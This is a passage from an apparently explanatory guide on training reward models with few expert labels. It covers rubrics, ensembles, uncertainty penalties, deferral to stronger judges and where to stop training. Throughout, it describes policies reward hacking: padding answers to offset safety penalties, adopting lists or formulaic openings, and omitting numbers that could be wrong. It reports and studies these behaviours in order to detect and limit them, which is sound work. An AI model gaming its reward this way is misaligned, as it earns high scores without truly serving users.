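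These reward models also improved policies. Each policy first learned to imitate high-scoring answers and was then trained against the matching reward model. The content score rose from 60.6 to 66.7, compared with 60.9 when the reward depended only on the correctness of the final answer. The reasoning score rose by less than half a point. No policy was trained against Skywork's reward model, so the experiment can't show whether the legal rubrics gave a better training signal than general preferences.

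### What rubrics leave out

Experts often recognise a bad answer before they can say what is wrong with it. A rubric contains only what someone put into words, and a policy trained against it isn't rewarded for preserving anything else. Suppose the warfarin rubric awards points for mentioning bleeding, suggesting paracetamol and recommending a call to the prescriber. An answer could do all three, add that one or two ibuprofen tablets will be fine, and still get full marks, even though the pharmacist would reject it immediately.

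In the legal experiments, choosing answers with an incomplete rubric could be worse than choosing at random. Some of the content questions ask for the length of a prison sentence. Choosing among the five answers at random gave the correct length 28.5% of the time, while choosing the answer that best identified the parties gave it only 7.6% of the time. Using all four content criteria raised the figure to 33.1%, but the general Skywork model, which had no legal rubric, reached 49.8%. Either the full rubric still missed much of what made those answers right, or the AI judge couldn't apply it well enough.

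In later rounds with Ye and Benton's story rubrics, the policy's stories came close to the maximum rubric score even after Opus had rewritten the rubric using new gradings, while Opus's own scores stopped improving. Fine-tuning on the same expert's gradings continued to help, so those gradings contained usable information that the rubrics hadn't conveyed. The expert's judgement may have been too subtle for a short list of criteria, or Qwen3-8B may have been unable to follow the instructions. Either way, teams should keep the full written feedback as well as the rubric, so they can train on the feedback once they have enough.

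Policies can also exploit the way a rubric adds up its points. When Geng and colleagues replaced the safety veto with a milder penalty, the policy began writing very long answers, which earned enough other points to make up for the violations. The veto itself protects only against errors that someone has thought to list. In one of their examples, an answer to a worried couple claimed "15+ years" of experience reviewing such reports. It earned a bonus for empathy but lost the comparison because a safety criterion covered false credentials.

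The AI judge adds errors of its own. Qwen3-32B, which scored the answers in ClinAlign, matched GPT-4.1's judgements on 87.6% of criteria, so it would differ from GPT-4.1 on about two criteria in a rubric of 15. If the judge consistently makes the same error, such as giving credit for a warning buried under reassurance, a policy can learn to trigger it.

Experts don't have to write every criterion in advance, and they are often better at correcting one when they see it applied to a real answer. Geng and colleagues describe a question that began "If you are a doctor", where the AI-drafted rubric failed a helpful answer for disclosing that it was written by an AI. An expert pointed out that the disclosure was a safety requirement and that the answer only needed a doctor's professional tone. The corrected rule then applied to other questions of the same kind. Such corrections are most useful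 when experts see answers from the partly trained policy, since those show the loopholes the policy has learned to exploit.

There is also some evidence that gains from rubrics carry over to tasks the rubrics don't cover. On Arena-Hard, a set of general prompts, the policy trained on physician-revised medical rubrics improved from 15.0 to 39.7 on hard prompts and from 13.2 to 55.3 on creative writing. This would be surprising if it had learned only to satisfy medical checklists. But AI judges scored Arena-Hard, and they may reward the organised, thorough style that rubrics encourage. HealthBench can't measure what rubrics miss, because it also scores answers by rubric. Lyu and colleagues did not have physicians compare the trained policy's answers with the original policy's.

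A team can test a rubric by finding pairs of answers with equal scores and asking two specialists to choose between them independently. If the rubric covers everything the specialists care about, they should agree only about half the time. If they agree on 70% of the pairs, they share a standard that the rubric lacks, and their reasons are the best place to look for it. Testing 100 pairs would cost $7,500 and measure the agreement rate to within about ten percentage points.

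## Limiting and checking optimisation against a small-data reward model

As a policy is optimised against a reward model, its score can rise both because its outputs improve and because it exploits the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. A team with few labels left can still make these errors harder to exploit, and it can use the remaining labels to detect when the policy is doing so.

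### Scoring answers by a lower bound

The reward models in an ensemble tend to agree on answers like those in the training data and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. A team can use this disagreement to score unfamiliar answers cautiously:

lower-bound reward = mean score − k × spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the members' scores, and k sets how cautious the team wants to be. Suppose five reward models score the two answers to the warfarin question:

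| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Spread | Mean − spread | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, advises against ibuprofen | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| B, longer and friendlier | 2.4, 0.3, 1.9, 0.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.2 |

B scores higher on the mean, but A scores higher on the lower bound for any k above about 0.25. A policy trained on the mean would learn to write answers like B because two of the five reward models overrate them.

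The ensemble members' scores must be on a common scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding 3 to all of one member's scores for a prompt changes none of its preferences, but it inflates the spread between members. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with an extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious rules for combining the scores of several reward models. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the mean. The labels came from a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model that others had trained on human preferences. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-N and 44-million-parameter proxies,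 ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation up to 12,500 draws, but the plain mean did when labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it. A small penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the policy then improved much less. An ensemble of four or five reward models was enough.

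The variance penalty can also be derived from a worst-case argument, one of two routes that *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) takes to a cautious reward. Treat an answer's reward as a probability distribution, and imagine an adversary who can replace it with a worse one at a price of t per unit of KL divergence. If the distribution is normal with variance s², the adversary can push the expected reward, with the price added back, no lower than

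mean − s²/(2t)

This is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2t). Coste and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 worked best in best-of-N, and this value corresponds to t = 1.

A team that trains only the scoring layer can get the uncertainty of each score from the information matrix it used to choose comparisons, so it doesn't need to train five reward models. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared this method with three others, including two kinds of ensemble, on training sets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons labelled mostly by AI. The information-matrix method ranked highest in most settings. The starting model mattered more than the method, and both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better starting from a Skywork reward model than from an ordinary language model. The study measured how well each method's uncertainty estimates predicted its errors, but it did not train any policies.

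### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members make. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such errors in reward models trained on published human labels from non-specialists. The labelers had compared chatbot answers, compared summaries, or judged whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources. In some ensembles, all members started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in fine-tuning. For others, the team pretrained five language models from scratch.

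Summaries chosen by separately pretrained ensembles beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretrained model and 85.3% for single reward models. A larger reward model trained on the same human labels judged these comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell as training went on, most often with single reward models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles.

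Even the separately pretrained ensembles allowed several kinds of reward hacking. About 8% of both the chosen and the rejected chatbot answers in the preference data were formatted as lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source. But policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since an omitted number can't be wrong, and a medical policy that did the same would leave out doses.

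Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles detect uncertainty about close calls well but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where all members can err in the same direction. Mixing AI judges doesn't necessarily help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models rated a policy's answers to school maths problems, with no human labels. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training it kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell.

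A small label set adds another error that all the models in an ensemble share. If five reward models train on the same 1,066 labels, their spread reflects random starting points and data order, but not which labels the team happened to collect. The team could instead train each model on a random resample of the labels, drawn with replacement. Each model would then see only about 670 different labels, and would still learn some chance patterns. A worthless feature that matches 56% of the labels by chance would match between 53% and 59% in nearly every resample, so every model would still learn to reward it.

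Tests of these methods with as few labels as an expert team has are hard to find. Coste and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found that ensembles helped at every size. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used the same AI judge and trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Reward hacking was more apparent with less data and with noisy labels, but even the smallest set was more than nine times the size of the specialist training set. With a thousand labels, the members of an ensemble should disagree more, so the lower bound could catch more errors, but they should also share more errors, which it can't catch.

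### Adding penalties during training

Shared errors often become obvious once the policy has exploited them for a while, as when most of the counselling policy's replies began with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues built a system that looks for such habits during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their rewards and can add one penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favour. A second language model checks every answer against the current penalties, and each one that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. The system drops a penalty when none of the sampled answers trigger it.

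The reward models were the same as in the earlier runs, one based on clinical psychologists' annotations and the other on non-specialist readers' preferences. AI judges scored the results:

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Scores still fell slightly after the peak, but much less. The method can only respond to a habit after it appears, so the share of "Okay" openings grew just as fast as before until a penalty specifically covered them. It also depends on a language model detecting the problem, and a subtle dosing error may be harder to spot than a repeated opening.

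The method requires no new expert labels, but having experts review the penalties could make it safer. The counselling run produced 20 penalties, which a psychologist could read in about an hour. Some habits that a language model might classify as formulaic may be good practice, such as ending every reply about warfarin with advice to call the prescriber.

### Asking a stronger judge

A reward model that estimates its own uncertainty can pass difficult comparisons to a better judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 6,766 comparisons labelled by the HelpSteer2 annotators. The stronger judge was DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict.

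The reward model takes both answers as input together and estimates the difference between their rewards. It also calculates an uncertainty that starts at 1 and grows as a pair becomes less like the training pairs, a difference that ensembles tend to underestimate. This uncertainty is separate from how close the two answers are in quality, because a stronger judge adds little when they are about equally good.

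If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the system uses the reward model's estimate. If it is above, DeepSeek-R1 picks a winner or declares a tie, which counts as a difference of zero. During training, the policy generates four answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward is its average lead over the other three.

Xu and colleagues first measured accuracy on RM-Bench and compared their rule with sending the same number of pairs at random:

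| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| all | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending the most uncertain 27% of pairs worked nearly as well as sending 44% at random.

The benefit for policies was smaller. On Arena-Hard, which AI judges score, the starting policy had a win rate of 24.5%. Training against the reward model alone raised this to 28.1%. Deferring 18.3% of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, raised it to 29.8%, while deferring a similar share chosen at random gave 28.5%. One of the random runs scored 26.5%, worse than with no deferral, so gaps of a point or two may be noise. Xu and colleagues report only the finished policies, so the results don't show whether deferral delays overoptimisation.

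Specialists would be too expensive to use in place of DeepSeek-R1 during training. The run that deferred 18.3% of pairs made 21,363 requests, which would cost about $800,000 at $37.50 each. A strong AI judge is affordable, but it helps only if it agrees with the experts on the pairs it receives. None of the five AI judges that Nagar and colleagues tested did better than chance at predicting surgeons' choices on spine cases, so deferring to one of them could have made the rewards worse. The team can check for agreement by comparing the AI judge's choices with existing expert labels, especially on the pairs where the reward model is least certain.

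Xu and colleagues also suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people and adding their judgements to the training data. This is practical for experts if it happens between training runs.

### Where to stop

The simplest limit is a cap on KL divergence, or on N in best-of-N. The √min(log M, K) law gives a rough cap in theory, but it depends on a quantity that is unknown for real datasets. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acts only as a form of early stopping. If that holds, the team still needs a stopping point when it uses a penalty. The team has to find the limit by having experts judge the policy's answers.

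Fortunately, the limit doesn't have to be exact. Gao and colleagues' two formulas for the gold reward also show how much of the best possible gain is left if training stops too early or too late. If c is the square root of the KL divergence at the stopping point, divided by its value at the peak, the share of the peak gain that remains is

best-of-N: c(2 − c)

reinforcement learning: c(1 − log c)

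| KL divergence when training stops | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter of the best value | 75% | 85% |
| half | 91% | 95% |
| double | 83% | 92% |
| four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping somewhat early does less harm than stopping late by the same factor. The team can therefore save a copy of the policy each time the KL divergence doubles and ask experts to judge only those copies. The formulas describe smooth averages, but a policy can also collapse suddenly, as Ye and Benton saw, so the team should look at some answers between checks.

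Experts should compare the newest copy directly with the best earlier one. Suppose two copies beat the starting policy 60% and 55% of the time, each measured on 100 comparisons. The difference is five points, with a margin of error of about 14. If the experts instead spend the same 200 judgements comparing the two copies directly, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the better one will win 55% of the time. That is also five points from even, but the margin of error is seven.

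Even direct comparison detects only large declines. Suppose the policy at its peak beats the starting policy 65% of the time. In the best-of-N formula, the whole gain is gone at four times the peak's KL divergence, so experts would prefer the peak policy's answers 65% of the time, and 100 judgements would usually be enough to detect the decline. At double the peak's KL divergence, only 17% of the gain is lost, and experts would prefer the peak policy's answers about 53% of the time, which is too close to a tie to detect with 100 judgements. Reinforcement learning declines more slowly, and reliably detecting the decline even at four times the peak's KL divergence would take about 540 judgements.

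These checks quickly use up a small labelling budget. In Ye and Benton's prompt-based runs, most of the gradings went to choosing rubrics and watching for overoptimisation. Some warning signs need no expert labels, and the team can use them to decide when to ask the experts. It can track answer length, common openings and the share of answers with lists, and compare them with the training data. It can also track disagreement within an ensemble. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on an ensemble's plain mean, the variance between members rose to two to three times its starting value.

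A second reward model is less useful as a monitor. Splitting the data between two reward models, as in the Anthropic experiment that Lambert describes, would leave each with only 533 of the 1,066 labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built on the same pretrained language model often overrate the same answers, so the second would often miss the first one's errors.

Instead of always taking the top-scoring of N answers, the team can use soft best-of-N, which picks one at random but favours those with higher scores. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen setting reached the same peak gold reward as ordinary best-of-N, and the gold reward then stayed almost level instead of falling. Choosing that setting requires gold scores, though, and the team would again have to pay experts for them.

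### What a small test set can show

Held-back comparisons measure a reward model's accuracy with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)

where n is the number of test comparisons. At 75% accuracy, 200 comparisons give a 95% interval of about ±6 points, and 1,000 give about ±2.7.

To compare two reward models, the team should test both on the same n expert-labelled comparisons. Only the comparisons on which the models disagree affect the difference in accuracy, because exactly one model matches the expert on each of them. If the models disagree on a fraction q of the comparisons, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about √(q/n). The true difference must be about 2.8 times this standard error for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

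| Test comparisons | Cost | Margin of error at 75% | Detectable difference, q = 10% | Detectable difference, q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3,750 | ±8.5 points | 8.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 200 | $7,500 | ±6.0 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 267 | $10,013 | ±5.2 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | $37,500 | ±2.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Expert mistakes make this worse. If specialists are right 82% of the time, random errors shrink a real difference in accuracy between two reward models to 64% of its size. With 267 comparisons and q at 20%, the models would have to differ by about 12 points in true accuracy for the test to detect the difference reliably. Most improvements a team might hope for from a better selection rule or a different weight on crowd labels are smaller than that.

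When many reward models are compared on the same test set, the highest score also tends to overstate that model's accuracy. If ten models are equally accurate and each pair disagrees on 20% of the 267 comparisons, the highest score will on average be about three percentage points above the model's true accuracy.

### Why accuracy on old answers is not enough

Even a larger test set would have a more basic problem, because its answers predate the policy's training. Suppose 2% of the test comparisons include an answer with some unusual flaw, and the reward model always wrongly scores the flawed answer higher. If it is right on 76.5% of the others, its overall accuracy is 75%. In a test set of 267, only about five comparisons contain the flaw, too few for anyone to notice a pattern. The policy then learns to produce the flaw because it earns a higher reward. Once 60% of comparisons include the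 flaw, the reward model's accuracy is 31%.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw the same problem with real reward models. They trained 25 for each task and model size, and the models' accuracies on held-back comparisons of summaries and chatbot answers had a standard deviation of less than one point. Yet when picking the best of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining made different choices more than half the time. During reinforcement learning, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the policy's answers, and their test accuracy couldn't be used to predict which would remain reliable.

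Liu and colleagues compare this to selective inference, the branch of statistics that deals with results chosen because they looked good. Optimisation selects answers with high scores, including those the reward model overrates most, whereas test answers are chosen at random.

Baldo and colleagues' original and retrained counselling reward models differed by only 0.13 points in test accuracy. If the two models disagreed on 10% of test comparisons, confirming that gap would take more than 400,000 comparisons. Even then, the result would not show which model was safer to optimise against.

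### Dividing 1,333 labels

The team therefore needs expert verdicts on the policy's new answers as well as on old ones. One reasonable division of the $50,000 budget is:

| Use | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First training set | 700 | $26,250 |
| Test set of ordinary answers | 200 | $7,500 |
| Checks on the policy during training, three of 100 | 300 | $11,250 |
| Final comparison with the starting policy | 133 | $4,988 |

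Cutting the training set from 1,066 labels to 700 adds little loss if the team refits 20 weights of a general-purpose reward model. Under the k/(2n) formula, the extra loss rises from 0.009 to 0.014, a difference of about 2% of the possible improvement over guessing. A team that trains many more weights would see a larger increase and should move some labels back to training.

The team can also add the 300 labels from the checks to the training set, bringing it to 1,000, then retrain the reward model and train the policy again. These labels cover the kinds of answers that the policy has learned to write, where the first reward model was extrapolating. If that model scored a new answer 4 points above an old one and the pharmacist prefers the old one, the label has about 50 times as much effect on the next training update as one that confirms the prediction.

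The team should keep the 200 test labels and the 133 final ones out of training, and should not use the final ones to choose when to stop. If five copies of the policy were equally good and the team kept the one with the highest win rate on 100 judgements each, that win rate would be about six points too high on average. With 133 fresh comparisons, the margin of error is 8.5 points, which is enough to confirm that a policy with a 65% win rate is better than its starting version, but usually not enough for one with 55%.
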